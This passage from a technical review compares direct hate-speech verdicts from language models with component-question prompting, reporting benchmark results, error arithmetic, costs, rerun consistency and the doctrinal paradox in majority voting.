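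5. The team repeats the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9.

They covered seven subjects, including hate speech, harassment and self-harm. For each, they wrote one moderate policy and four stricter or more permissive ones. For some subjects they added versions that differed in a single detail, such as whether a particular group was protected, which brought the total to between 15 and 25 policies.

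SafetyKit reasons through each post in several passes before labelling it. CoPE learned to reproduce those labels in one step, so its success isn't evidence that reasoning is unnecessary. Nobody checks a post that SafetyKit labels wrongly under both versions of a policy, so the review process also misses those errors.

Chakrabarti and colleagues tested hate speech on an internal set, for which they had held back both posts and policy variations from training, and on the public ETHOS comments. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1:

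| Model | Internal set | ETHOS |
|---|---|---|
| CoPE | 0.89 / 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 0.88 / 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.97 / 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 0.78 / 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 / 0.96 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.92 / 0.74 |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 0.88 / 0.64 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.79 / 0.83 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.68 / 0.98 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.82 / 0.82 |

The internal test is more relevant because the correct label depends on the policy. CoPE did slightly better than GPT-4o, a far larger model, and much better than Llama 3.1 8B, which is about CoPE's size but lacks its training. However, the developers ran these tests themselves, and the labels came from the same process as the training labels, which favours CoPE.

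The ETHOS result is weak evidence of whether a model follows a policy, because LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma, which judge posts by built-in categories, came within two points of CoPE. When Paschalides and colleagues gave CoPE the definitions of four datasets, its agreement with the labels fell on three of them, though this could be because the labels don't follow the definitions.

To keep CoPE's training policies unambiguous, Chakrabarti and colleagues also avoided criteria that involve inferring an author's intentions. Both the Rabat test and Article 1(1)(a) of the EU Framework Decision require intention, so CoPE's scores don't measure how well it would apply either.

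### Definitions and statutes in the prompt

Most models have had no training like CoPE's, so there is more reason to worry that they apply their own idea of hate speech. Several experiments have compared direct verdicts with and without a definition or statute in the prompt.

Melis and colleagues collected 20 definitions of hate speech and identified 14 components. The four basic ones are the form of communication, the target, the harmful content, and the characteristic for which someone attacks the target. Four more add detail to these. The other six add new information, such as exceptions, possible consequences, or that hate speech can be implicit. From these components they built a series of definitions with matching wording, so that the definitions differed only in their components.

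They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Flan-T5 XL on HateCheck, Dynamic and Measuring Hate Speech, with 3,901 texts from each dataset. Every prompt asked for a direct verdict. The scores are macro-F1, and the last column gives the best of the 17 definitions they built for each model and dataset:

| Model | Dataset | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best built definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
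| Llama 3 8B | HateCheck | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| | Dynamic | 0.721 | 0.739 | 0.742 |
| | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.759 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| Mistral 7B | HateCheck | 0.786 | 0.751 | 0.817 |
| | Dynamic | 0.561 | 0.538 | 0.622 |
| | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.791 | 0.771 | 0.782 |
| Flan-T5 XL | HateCheck | 0.722 | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| | Dynamic | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.642 |
| | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.742 | 0.748 | 0.755 |

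The dataset's own definition, which ought to fit its labels best, helped in four of the nine cases and hurt in five. It helped Flan-T5 every time and hurt Mistral every time. The best built definition beat having no definition in six cases, but that comparison favors the definitions because the best one was chosen using the test data. Llama 3 may have scored high on HateCheck without a definition because the sentences were in its training data, as Melis and colleagues suspect.

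One result for Mistral supports the objection. Mistral scored 0.786 on HateCheck with a definition that covered malevolent content toward any group or individual, and 0.782 with a stricter one that required the hostility to be based on a characteristic shared by the group's members. The scores barely differed, even though the two definitions should lead to different verdicts on, for example, abuse of estate agents. Gains and losses may have cancelled out, but Melis and colleagues conclude that Mistral's built-in concept of hate speech is close to offensive language in general.

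In other results, the prompt's wording did affect the verdicts. Without a definition of hate speech, Mistral misclassified 35% of HateCheck's misleading but harmless sentences, and this fell to 23% with a definition that excluded attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. A note that hate speech can be implicit reduced its errors on another group of difficult sentences from 19% to 16%. A moderator can therefore steer a direct verdict to some extent by naming the kind of case the model gets wrong.

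The evidence on statutes is older and less encouraging. For *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with training in law or criminology whether each of 100 hateful English tweets about women or immigrants was prosecutable in Greece, Italy and the UK. A tweet's score was the number of experts who said yes, from 0 to 3. Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 70B then rated the tweets, with and without the country's law in the prompt. For prompts without examples, the table gives the average distance between the model's rating and the experts' score, so lower is better. The last column, calculated from the published label counts, shows the error of a program that always answered "not prosecutable".

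| Law | Qwen2, without / with the law | Llama 3, without / with the law | Always "not prosecutable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1.26 / 1.24 | 1.58 / 1.74 | 0.76 |
| Italy | 1.33 / 1.07 | 1.84 / 1.94 | 0.76 |
| UK | 1.31 / 1.51 | 1.72 / 1.42 | 0.68 |

Adding the law reduced the error in three of the six pairs and increased it in the other three. Counting the prompts that included labelled examples, the error fell in 16 of 30 pairs. Korre and colleagues are therefore right to report that the law helped in the majority of cases, though the majority is narrow.

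More seriously, whether or not they were given the law, both models did worse than the program that always says no. To make errors this large, the models must have rated many tweets as more prosecutable than the experts did. This resembles the scope drift that von Cossel describes.

The experts' scores were themselves uncertain. For Greek law, the average kappa between pairs of experts was only 0.19. Two experts saw no clear racial motive in the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall", while the third considered the hashtag and the political climate and judged it prosecutable. The tweet's meaning depends on how its parts interact, but the experts disagreed even though they read it as a whole.

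Ludwig and colleagues' German experiment was no more encouraging. Adding the text of section 130 to the direct prompt did not improve any of their four models' agreement with the experts. Evidently, Command R+ could use a statute to recognise that a post was outside the law's subject but could not apply the right statute well.

Small models have had the same difficulty more recently. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, Bateni (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B on HateCheck. Each prompt contained either no definition of hate speech, the definition written by HateCheck's creators, or a version organised by criteria. Bateni tested each option without examples and with three ways of choosing examples, for a total of 36 combinations of model and prompt. Definitions did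 not reliably improve performance and sometimes reduced it.

Examples generally helped more, and the best results often came from retrieving examples similar in meaning to the sentence being classified. Many HateCheck sentences come from templates, so if the examples also came from HateCheck, some would be nearly identical to that sentence. Bateni also found that larger models gained more from richer prompts, while the smallest often got worse as prompts became more complex. A long policy may therefore be a poor choice for the smallest and cheapest models.

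All of these experiments measure agreement with human labels, so they can't prove that a model ignored the definition. The best evidence for the objection is Ludwig and colleagues' wrong-section test and Mistral's near-identical scores under two different definitions, because in both cases changing the definition should have changed the verdicts.

### When agreement with the labels is enough

A supporter of the direct verdict can accept all this and reply that only the result matters. If the verdicts a model gives without a definition match the judgement of the people who set a platform's standard, the platform gains nothing by making the model apply one.

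This is a reasonable reply for a forum that wants to hide abuse quickly and lets users appeal to a person. The forum still needs evidence of the match. Paschalides and colleagues advise platforms to test a model on a sample labelled under their own policy, and to consider whether false alarms or missed posts do more harm. A model that passes this test is good enough for the forum's purpose, whatever its verdicts are based on.

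An overall score can hide failures on the posts for which the policy matters. If the policy and the ordinary idea of hate speech agree on 950 of 1,000 posts, a model that ignored the policy and applied the ordinary idea perfectly would be right 95% of the time but wrong on all 50 posts where the two disagree. A test sample therefore needs plenty of such posts.

Differences between national laws produce many such posts. The Italian law that Korre and colleagues used doesn't cover gender, so a tweet that abuses women can fall outside it and still be punishable in Greece or the UK. A model that relies on its own definition of hate speech will give the same verdict under all three laws. The reply fails for these posts, because anyone who swaps one country's law for another's in the prompt needs the verdict to change when the law requires it.

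If a decision must rest on a stated law, even perfect agreement with the labels isn't enough. A prosecutor has to establish each element of the offence, and a user who appeals against a removal needs to know which part of the rule the post broke, but a single label doesn't include this detail. CoPE has the same limitation, and Chakrabarti and colleagues list explanations as future work. A direct verdict can still be useful earlier, for choosing which posts a lawyer should read.

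## Accuracy: what direct comparisons show

In most experiments that compare component questions with a direct verdict, the component version also comes with definitions, worked examples or a rule fitted to labelled data, which the direct prompt usually lacks. Paschalides and colleagues designed their HateDecide evaluation to avoid these differences by giving each model the same information in both conditions and changing only the answer they asked for. Asking for a separate answer to each component question significantly improved accuracy in a fifth of their main comparisons and significantly reduced it in more than a third.

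### Ten models and four rules

Six of the ten entries are *structured decision models*, which take a text and a question, choose one answer from a fixed list, and give every option a score. Jev is a commercial service from TypeSafe AI, which has not disclosed how it works. Laya is a small text encoder, Decider is a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for this kind of choice, and Bespoke-Nimble is a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training. SemIf is only an interface that reads the probability an ordinary language model assigns to each permitted answer. It accounts for two entries because Paschalides and colleagues ran it with two Qwen3.5 models (2B and 4B). The other four entries are CoPE, BART, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol.

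| Dataset | Test texts | Hateful | The rule returns "hate" if the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 4,120 | 55% | is intentional AND (supports a hateful entity OR (targets a covered group AND is hostile)) |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 3,203 | 24% | targets someone for an innate characteristic AND is malicious or hostile out of prejudice |
| HateXplain | 1,924 | 31% | targets a social group or its members AND expresses hatred or means to demean them |
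| HateCheck | 3,728 | 69% | targets a protected group or a member as such AND abuses that same target |

Paschalides and colleagues wrote the questions and rules themselves from each dataset's documentation, and froze them before testing.

In both conditions, the prompt contained the definition, the rule, and a glossary of every component question with its possible answers. In one condition, the model then answered "hate" or "non-hate". In the other, it answered the component questions, and a program applied the rule to its answers. Every model judged the same texts in both conditions. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, Paschalides and colleagues resampled each test set 10,000 times and recalculated the difference each time. They called a change significant only if the resulting interval, widened to allow for the number of comparisons, excluded zero.

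This control makes the comparison fair, but it means the direct prompt also contained the component questions, which a model can use without being asked to answer each one. The experiment therefore tests whether *answering* the questions helps a model that already has them in its prompt. It doesn't test how using component questions compares with simply asking "Is this hate speech?"

### Six gains, eleven losses

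Each cell gives macro-F1 for the direct verdict, then for component answers with the fixed rule:

| Model | Dynamic | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.826 / 0.843 | 0.691 / 0.682 | 0.738 / 0.729 | 0.960 / 0.957 |
| Laya | 0.655 / 0.534 | 0.695 / 0.732 | 0.733 / 0.775 | 0.701 / 0.690 |
| Decider | 0.586 / 0.552 | 0.801 / 0.707 | 0.677 / 0.706 | 0.730 / 0.390 |
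| SemIf/Qwen3.5-2B | 0.479 / 0.534 | 0.220 / 0.578 | 0.416 / 0.456 | 0.483 / 0.411 |
| SemIf/Qwen3.5-4B | 0.674 / 0.655 | 0.719 / 0.681 | 0.688 / 0.695 | 0.782 / 0.754 |
| Bespoke-Nimble | 0.740 / 0.702 | 0.584 / 0.549 | 0.518 / 0.531 | 0.780 / 0.785 |
| CoPE | 0.826 / 0.824 | 0.676 / 0.667 | 0.641 / 0.637 | 0.936 / 0.940 |
| BART | 0.355 / 0.393 | 0.196 / 0.196 | 0.237 / 0.239 | 0.407 / 0.407 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.858 / 0.851 | 0.691 / 0.627 | 0.677 / 0.622 | 0.974 / 0.950 |
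| GPT-6 Sol | 0.897 / 0.895 | 0.682 / 0.683 | 0.776 / 0.720 | 0.976 / 0.978 |

On the first three datasets, component answers significantly raised macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11; the other 13 were inconclusive. On HateCheck, they lowered it in 3 of 10 comparisons and raised it in none. CoPE, Bespoke-Nimble and the two commercial language models had no significant gain on any dataset.

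The largest gain came from SemIf with the 2B model. When asked directly, it labelled almost every comment in Measuring Hate Speech as hateful and scored 0.220, about half of what a program would get by calling every comment harmless. Using component answers raised the score to 0.578 and removed 1,255 false alarms. In 96% of those cases, the model had labelled the comment as abusive but not targeting anyone's identity, so the target question worked as it should. The improved score is still far below the 0.801 that Decider's direct verdict achieved on the same comments.

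A program that labelled everything as hate would score 0.355 on Dynamic, 0.196 on Measuring Hate Speech, 0.236 on HateXplain and 0.407 on HateCheck. BART's direct scores match these almost exactly, so its improvement on Dynamic started from a classifier that did not distinguish hate from other text at all.

At the opposite extreme, Decider's recall on HateCheck fell from 0.76 to 0.17, so it missed roughly 1,500 more hateful sentences. Its macro-F1 of 0.390 was lower than it would have got by flagging everything. Laya's recall on Dynamic fell from 0.55 to 0.28, most often because it judged a hateful text to be unintentional. The rule for Dynamic always requires intent, so a wrong answer to that one question was enough to classify a hateful text as not hateful.

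GPT-6 Sol was the strongest model on three of the four datasets. Its score hardly changed on Dynamic (0.897 to 0.895) but fell significantly on HateXplain (0.776 to 0.720).

### The arithmetic of an AND rule

Some of these losses follow from the way an AND rule multiplies errors. Suppose a model recognises an element that is present with probability 0.9 and wrongly accepts one that is absent with probability 0.2, and suppose its errors are independent. A text that lacks *k* of *n* required elements then passes the rule with probability 0.9^(n−k) × 0.2^k:

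| Required elements | Text meets all of them | Text fails exactly one | Text fails exactly two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Going from two elements to six lowers recall by 28 points but lowers the false alarm rate among texts that fail one element by only 6 points. The ratio between the first two columns is always 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, because both kinds of text meet each added element, which multiplies both probabilities by 0.9. With more elements, the classifier therefore misses more hateful texts and is no better at telling them apart from near misses.

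A direct verdict that caught 90% of hateful texts and wrongly flagged 20% of near misses would have the same ratio and a higher recall. Factor-by-factor prompting can do better only if the component questions are easier to answer than the overall one. With six elements, a model would have to recognise each with probability 0.983 to catch 90% of hateful texts.

A strict rule is much more effective against texts that fail several elements, as the last column shows. Most ordinary platform traffic is of this kind, so a rule could be useful there if the direct verdict flags many such texts. HateCheck was built from near misses, so it is a hard test for an AND rule.

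In practice, errors aren't independent, because one misreading can make several answers wrong. A model that misclassifies a racist joke as friendly banter will probably also label it as neither targeting nor abusing anyone. This overlap raises recall. If the two answers were always wrong on the same texts, the two-element rule would catch 90% of hateful texts instead of 81%. But the overlap hurts accuracy on near misses, because a model that detects a vicious insult may be more likely to label it as an attack on someone's identity. Luna and Sol gave all their answers in one response, so each answer could also influence the next.

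Independence between the questions can't explain Decider's low recall of 0.17 either. Two independent, equally accurate questions would each have to miss 59% of hateful sentences to produce it, so at least one of the questions must have been very badly suited to the model.

### Why the commercial models flagged more

Judging by the arithmetic, component answers should lower recall and raise precision. But with component answers, Luna and Sol had higher recall and lower precision on all three main datasets, catching more hateful texts but also wrongly flagging more texts that weren't hateful.

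An AND rule flags a text only if the model answers "yes" to every required question. So if recall rose with factor-by-factor prompting, the model must have answered "yes" to every required question for some hateful texts that it labeled "non-hate" when asked for a single verdict. Both prompts stated the rule, but the single verdicts on those texts were stricter than the rule.

The labels in HateXplain suggest a reason. Its non-hateful class combines 782 normal posts with 548 that annotators called offensive, and models do worst at telling offensive posts from hateful ones. In a separate three-label test on 1,000 of the posts, Sol labelled 42% of the offensive ones as hate. A post that uses a group's name as a crude insult can meet both of the rule's conditions and still strike an annotator as merely offensive. Two yes/no questions leave no room for that judgement of degree, which a direct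 question allows. Paschalides and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results. Sol's only sizeable loss was on HateXplain, where they had to borrow a definition from another dataset. Luna lost least on Dynamic, which has the most detailed annotation guidelines of the four datasets.

If the explanation is right, some of the accuracy is lost because the rule disagrees with the labels, and the model may have read the post correctly. Gaps in the definitions make such disagreements likely. *DefVerify* notes that few dataset definitions cover every aspect of hate speech, citing "white men are trash", whose label depends on whether a dominant group can be a target. Whoever writes the component questions has to settle such points, and may settle them differently from the annotators. The rule for Measuring Hate Speech, for instance, leaves out the needless labelling of groups,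 which that dataset's definition stresses.

### Moving the threshold instead

Asking component questions changes how readily a system flags a text. If the model gives a score, a moderator can do this more simply by changing the threshold. Such a model normally flags a text when its hate score exceeds 0.5, and raising the threshold produces fewer flags.

Paschalides and colleagues checked whether this alone would reproduce the gains. For three models, they took 200 labelled texts per dataset, found the threshold that gave the best macro-F1 on them, and applied it to the test texts. Each cell gives the ordinary direct verdict, the component answers, and the direct verdict with the tuned threshold:

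| Model | Dynamic | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.655 / 0.534 / 0.650 | 0.695 / 0.732 / 0.696 | 0.733 / 0.775 / 0.795 |
| SemIf/Qwen3.5-4B | 0.674 / 0.655 / 0.718 | 0.719 / 0.681 / 0.709 | 0.688 / 0.695 / 0.737 |
| Jev (800 texts per dataset) | 0.821 / 0.845 / 0.845 | 0.668 / 0.661 / 0.678 | 0.738 / 0.728 / 0.756 |

Component answers were significantly better than the tuned direct verdict in one of nine comparisons, Laya on Measuring Hate Speech, and significantly worse in three. The other five comparisons were inconclusive. Jev's gain on Dynamic disappeared because a single question with a better threshold also scored 0.845. For Laya on HateXplain, the tuned verdict scored higher than the component answers, but the difference could be due to chance.

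This is a serious problem for the accuracy argument, because it suggests that some of the benefit of splitting a question is only a change in strictness. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the control covered three models and left out the combination with the largest gain, SemIf with the 2B model. A tuned threshold also requires labelled texts, unlike component questions with a fixed rule. But 200 texts is a small number, and a platform needs a labelled sample anyway to check whether its system works.

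### Adding a definition to the prompt

Adding a dataset's definition to a bare direct prompt also helped about as often as it hurt, and the effect depended on both the model and the dataset. Each cell below gives the share of verdicts that changed, then the change in macro-F1 in percentage points:

| Model | Dynamic | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.7% / −0.5 | 10.6% / −2.7 | 7.9% / +3.9 | 2.8% / +0.1 |
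| Laya | 11.6% / −4.4 | 8.0% / +1.1 | 8.6% / +2.7 | 8.0% / −2.8 |
| Decider | 9.5% / +3.3 | 4.5% / −1.0 | 12.8% / −4.7 | 15.6% / +5.8 |
| SemIf/Qwen3.5-2B | 19.1% / +0.7 | 7.1% / −1.2 | 27.9% / +19.7 | 6.3% / +1.5 |
| SemIf/Qwen3.5-4B | 20.9% / −7.2 | 16.3% / +4.1 | 20.4% / +10.3 | 11.6% / −0.8 |
| Bespoke-Nimble | 21.2% / +5.3 | 19.3% / +3.3 | 6.3% / −1.4 | 16.0% / −3.7 |
| CoPE | 9.5% / −2.3 | 9.4% / −1.9 | 6.2% / −1.8 | 3.4% / −2.1 |

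Many verdicts can change while the overall score barely moves. For SemIf with the 2B model on Dynamic, the definition changed almost one verdict in five, but the corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. A platform that looked only at the overall score would conclude that the definition had no effect, though hundreds of users would have received a different decision.

In early trials, Paschalides and colleagues also tested a generic definition of their own on every dataset. It raised the 2B model's score on Measuring Hate Speech by 17.5 points, whereas the dataset's own definition lowered it by 1.2. On HateXplain, the generic definition raised Jev's score by 5.3 points, compared with 3.9 for the borrowed definition. The researchers did not test these differences for significance. Still, if a generic definition can do as well as the dataset's own, a higher score is poor evidence that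 the model applied the specific definition.

The definition comparison did not include Luna or Sol, so it leaves open whether the strongest models make better use of a definition.

### Time and money

How much time component questions add depends mainly on whether a model can answer them together. Decision times on HateCheck roughly doubled for the two SemIf configurations, Bespoke-Nimble and CoPE. CoPE's time, for example, rose from 266 to 533 milliseconds per sentence. Jev's rose only from 336 to 343 milliseconds and Luna's from 844 to 885, while Sol became slightly faster.

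Prices follow a different pattern from time. Jev's price per thousand HateCheck sentences rose by 64%, from $0.033 to $0.054, and by 139% on Dynamic, which has three questions. Sol's price rose by about 7%, from $1.177 to $1.256.

The choice of model affects cost far more than the choice of question. Component answers from Jev cost less than a twentieth as much as a direct verdict from Sol, and scored 0.957 on HateCheck against Sol's 0.976. A platform that wants component answers for its reviewers can therefore get them cheaply if it accepts a slightly weaker model. But HateCheck's sentences are short and artificial, and Jev trailed Sol by 7 points on Dynamic, a set of texts people wrote to fool classifiers.

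Spending money on a second model may also improve accuracy more than spending it on extra questions. In an exploratory analysis, Paschalides and colleagues kept Laya's direct verdicts except on the 20% of texts where it was least certain, which they sent to Sol. Macro-F1 rose from 0.658 to 0.729 on Dynamic, from 0.696 to 0.721 on Measuring Hate Speech and from 0.730 to 0.763 on HateXplain. Sending the same share to Luna made results on HateXplain worse, so the second model has to perform well on the dataset in question.

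### No reasoning and no component labels

In HateDecide, Paschalides and colleagues switched off reasoning for Luna and Sol, limited their output to 64 tokens and allowed no explanation. They also disabled the thinking modes of the Qwen models behind SemIf and Bespoke-Nimble. Component questions might help more if a model could reason through each one before answering.

The commercial models also returned their component answers without a verdict, so HateDecide provides no evidence about the method in which a model writes out its rulings, weighs them and reaches its own conclusion. Strictly speaking, it doesn't test factors either, because all four rules consist of required elements and alternatives.

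The texts also had no labels for targeting, abuse, scope or intent. So when component answers led to a wrong verdict, Paschalides and colleagues could see which answer had decided it, but not whether that answer was wrong or the rule matched the verdict labels poorly.

Two of the datasets do have labels for related properties. The decision models were good at naming the group that a HateCheck sentence mentions, with macro-F1 between 0.93 and 0.99. They were much worse at telling abuse of a whole group from abuse of one member (0.27 to 0.69), and at choosing among Dynamic's six types of conduct (0.19 to 0.54). These tasks differ in the number and frequency of their classes, so the scores don't prove that conduct is inherently harder to judge. Naming a group is also different from deciding whether a text attacks it, since counter-speech names the group it defends. But the pattern matches the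 German data, where annotators and models agreed more about who a post concerned than about whether it incited hatred.

### Why other experiments favour component questions

Several studies found clear gains from component questions. They differ from HateDecide in the direct prompt they used, the labels and the combination rule:

| Study | Direct condition | Reference labels | Combination rule | Result for component questions |
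|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paschalides and colleagues | Definition, rule and component list in the prompt | Overall judgements | Fixed, frozen before testing | Macro-F1 up in 6 of 30 comparisons, down in 11 |
| von Cossel | Section number only | Derived from component labels | Fixed, refined on about 50 posts | F1 up for five of six models |
| Girón and colleagues | Bare yes/no question | Overall judgements | Learned from other datasets | AUC up in 37 of 40 cells |
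| Goldzycher and Schneider | A single claim, "That contains hate speech" | Overall judgements | Fixed, written after an error analysis | Accuracy up 7.9 points on HateCheck, 10.0 on ETHOS |
| Zufall and colleagues | Classifier trained on the verdict | Derived from component labels | Fixed | F1 up from 0.39 to 0.42 |

In every study that reported a gain, the direct condition was weaker, usually because its prompt lacked material that the component questions included. Von Cossel's long-context baseline included the statute and definitions, and the Rulemap still had the higher F1 for five of the six models. Missing information therefore can't fully explain that difference. But that baseline also required the model to write out an analysis, which HateDecide's direct prompt did not.

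The direct classifier's initial performance seems to matter as much as its prompt. In HateDecide's results, the direct verdict scored below 0.5 in eight cells, and component answers did better in five of them. It scored 0.8 or more in nine cells, and component answers did better in only three, by at most 1.6 points. Part of this pattern is unavoidable because low scores have more room to rise, but it still helps explain the German result. Von Cossel's models, asked directly, flagged far too many lawful posts, and an AND rule is good at correcting that. Goldzycher and Schneider started from a similar problem.

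Their method also differs from factor-by-factor prompting because it keeps the direct verdict. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes the method as a main hypothesis with auxiliary ones that correct its mistakes. Most of these component checks only overrule a verdict of hate that looks like a false alarm. A bad check of this kind can wrongly clear a hateful text, but it doesn't have to establish that a text is hateful, as the answers under an AND rule do. HateDecide did not test this combination.

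The origin of the labels shifts the results in the same direction. In the two studies on German posts, the labels favour component methods because they were derived by rule from component answers. The annotators of Measuring Hate Speech and HateXplain judged each comment or post as a whole, so a component method loses points wherever their judgement differed from the rule. Which kind of label is better depends on the use. A prosecutor needs a verdict that follows from the elements of the offence, so labels derived from components suit that task better, provided the component labels are good. Overall judgements better suit a platform that wants to remove what its users regard as hateful.

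The legal task may also suit component questions because scope drift is a bigger danger there than in HateDecide's datasets, where a model's general sense of what is hateful mostly matches the definition. But the legal evidence is mixed. Ludwig and colleagues and Gnadt and colleagues found that splitting the question in itself brought little or no benefit.

Preparation also differed. The Rulemap and Goldzycher and Schneider's rules were prepared using trial texts, whereas Paschalides and colleagues fixed their questions in advance, which is the stricter test. A few hours of testing on sample texts might have exposed Laya's trouble with intent or whatever went wrong with Decider. Equal time spent on the direct prompt might have improved it as well, but none of these studies reports trying this.

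A learned rule could have fixed some of the same failures without anyone noticing them, by giving less weight to a question that a model answers badly. It would have had little room to do this on three of HateDecide's datasets, where two yes/no answers allow only four combinations. Girón and colleagues report gains in AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so the gains can't come from shifting one. The objection that component questions only change a system's strictness is therefore weaker against their result than against most, though the examples and labels may account for part of the gains.

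## Consistency: whether the same text gets the same answer again

A system can be right about most posts and still treat two copies of the same post differently. If a platform removes one copy and leaves the other up, users will call the decision arbitrary, and an overall accuracy score won't reveal the problem. A model may give a different answer to the identical text and prompt on a second run, which is a failure of rerun consistency. Rewording the prompt or reordering the questions may also change its answer. Two models may also disagree about the same text under the same prompt.

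No published study appears to compare how consistent factor-by-factor prompting and direct verdicts on hate speech are across reruns. HateDecide, for instance, reports no reruns. That leaves arithmetic and related experiments, which add definitions to a direct prompt, change the order of survey items, or use checklists to grade other kinds of text.

### Why identical prompts can give different answers

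A language model gives every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "hate" has a probability of 0.9 for a given text and "non-hate" 0.1, about one run in ten returns "non-hate". A higher temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more likely. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same text should get "hate" every time.

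Hosted models' answers vary even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,230 + 8, which rounds to 1,240.

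A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so the same prompt can produce slightly different probabilities at different times. Thinking Machines repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against the common explanation that the differences come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. Software that adds in the same order for every batch size fixes the problem.

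Differences this small can change a one-word verdict only if "hate" and "non-hate" are almost equally probable. A long answer has more places where they can change a word. *Temperature zero is not determinism* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a test in which the company sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts first differed around the 103rd token. A direct verdict ends long before that, but a written discussion of the six Rabat factors does not, and once one word differs, the model generates the rest from different text. The test didn't involve verdicts, so it doesn't show how often different wording leads to a different conclusion.

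### The arithmetic of a repeated verdict

If a model returns "hate" with probability *p*, two independent runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For a direct verdict with *p* = 0.9, that is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. With component questions, *p* depends on the combination rule:

| Question and probability of "yes" | Chance of "hate" | Same verdict in two runs | Same component answers in two runs |
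|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, 0.9 | 0.90 | 82% | – |
| Three required elements, 0.9 each | 0.73 | 60% | 55% |
| Three required elements, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.02 | 0.02 | 97% | 65% |
| Two alternatives, either one enough, 0.9 each | 0.99 | 98% | 67% |

An AND rule therefore makes a verdict less steady when every element is probably present but none is certain. It makes the verdict very steady when one element is almost surely absent, because the other answers can vary without changing the result. An OR rule has the opposite effect, so the verdict is steady when at least one element is clearly present. Article 1(1)(a) of the EU Framework Decision contains both kinds of rule, so its effect on consistency would differ from post to post.

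The 97% is an improvement only if the direct verdict is less consistent. If a direct question also gets "hate" with probability 0.02, two direct runs agree 96% of the time, and splitting the question barely helps. But a model prone to scope drift might return "hate" half the time for a vicious post that attacks an unprotected group. Two direct runs would then agree only 50% of the time, while a reliable "no" to the target question would keep the factor-by-factor verdict at "not hate".

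In the third row, the verdict almost always repeats, but the full set of three answers, shown in the last column, repeats only 65% of the time. This matters when decisions must come with reasons, because a user who appeals could get the same decision with a different explanation.

These figures assume that the three answers vary independently. If they always changed together, the verdict in the second row would repeat 82% of the time, like the direct one. A model that gives all its answers in one response probably falls somewhere in between. The figures also assume random sampling. At temperature zero, a model with a 0.9 probability of answering "yes" does so every time, and only near-ties can change. Three questions offer more chances of a near-tie than one, but near-ties affect far fewer texts than random sampling does.

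### Majority votes and the doctrinal paradox

A moderator can steady a model by running it several times and taking the majority answer. For a direct verdict there is only one way to count. For component answers there are two, and they can give opposite results, as in these three runs under the HateCheck rule:

| | Targets a protected group? | Abuses that group? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Yes | Yes | Hate |
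| Run 2 | Yes | No | Non-hate |
| Run 3 | No | Yes | Non-hate |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Non-hate |

If a moderator takes the majority answer to each question, both answers are "yes" and the rule returns "hate", but a majority vote on the verdicts returns "non-hate" by two to one.

Legal theorists call this the *doctrinal paradox*. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified it in courts with several judges, where a majority can find each element of a claim proven even though most judges reject the claim. Christian List and Philip Pettit generalised it in 2002 by proving that, for logically connected questions, no voting procedure can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, treat all voters alike, treat all questions alike, and always produce complete and consistent collective judgements.

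Under an AND rule, the two counts can differ in only one direction. If most runs find all the elements together, then most runs also find each element separately, but the reverse doesn't hold. Counting by component therefore flags everything that counting by verdict flags, and sometimes more. For the text with three elements at 0.9 each, a vote over three runs gives these results:

| Method | Chance of "hate" | Same result if the whole vote is repeated |
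|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict at 0.9, majority of three | 0.97 | 95% |
| Elements, majority on each, then the rule | 0.92 | 85% |
| Elements, rule in each run, then majority of verdicts | 0.82 | 70% |

For such a text, the two ways of counting component answers disagree in about one vote in ten. Counting by component is steadier, and it suits an authority that must give reasons, because the verdict follows from the majority answers. Counting by verdict could leave the authority explaining that a post meets both elements and still isn't hate speech. A criminal court that resolves doubts in favour of the accused might accept that to get fewer false alarms. Von Cossel's suggestion of a majority vote across several models requires the same choice. When the model weighs the factors itself, there is no rule to apply to the majority answers, so it is natural to count verdicts.

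### Measured reruns

Moderation systems look very steady when only their total scores are measured. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that screen language models' prompts and outputs, ran 45 configurations five times each, mostly at temperature zero. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was at most 0.0074, or about 10 texts out of 1,400.

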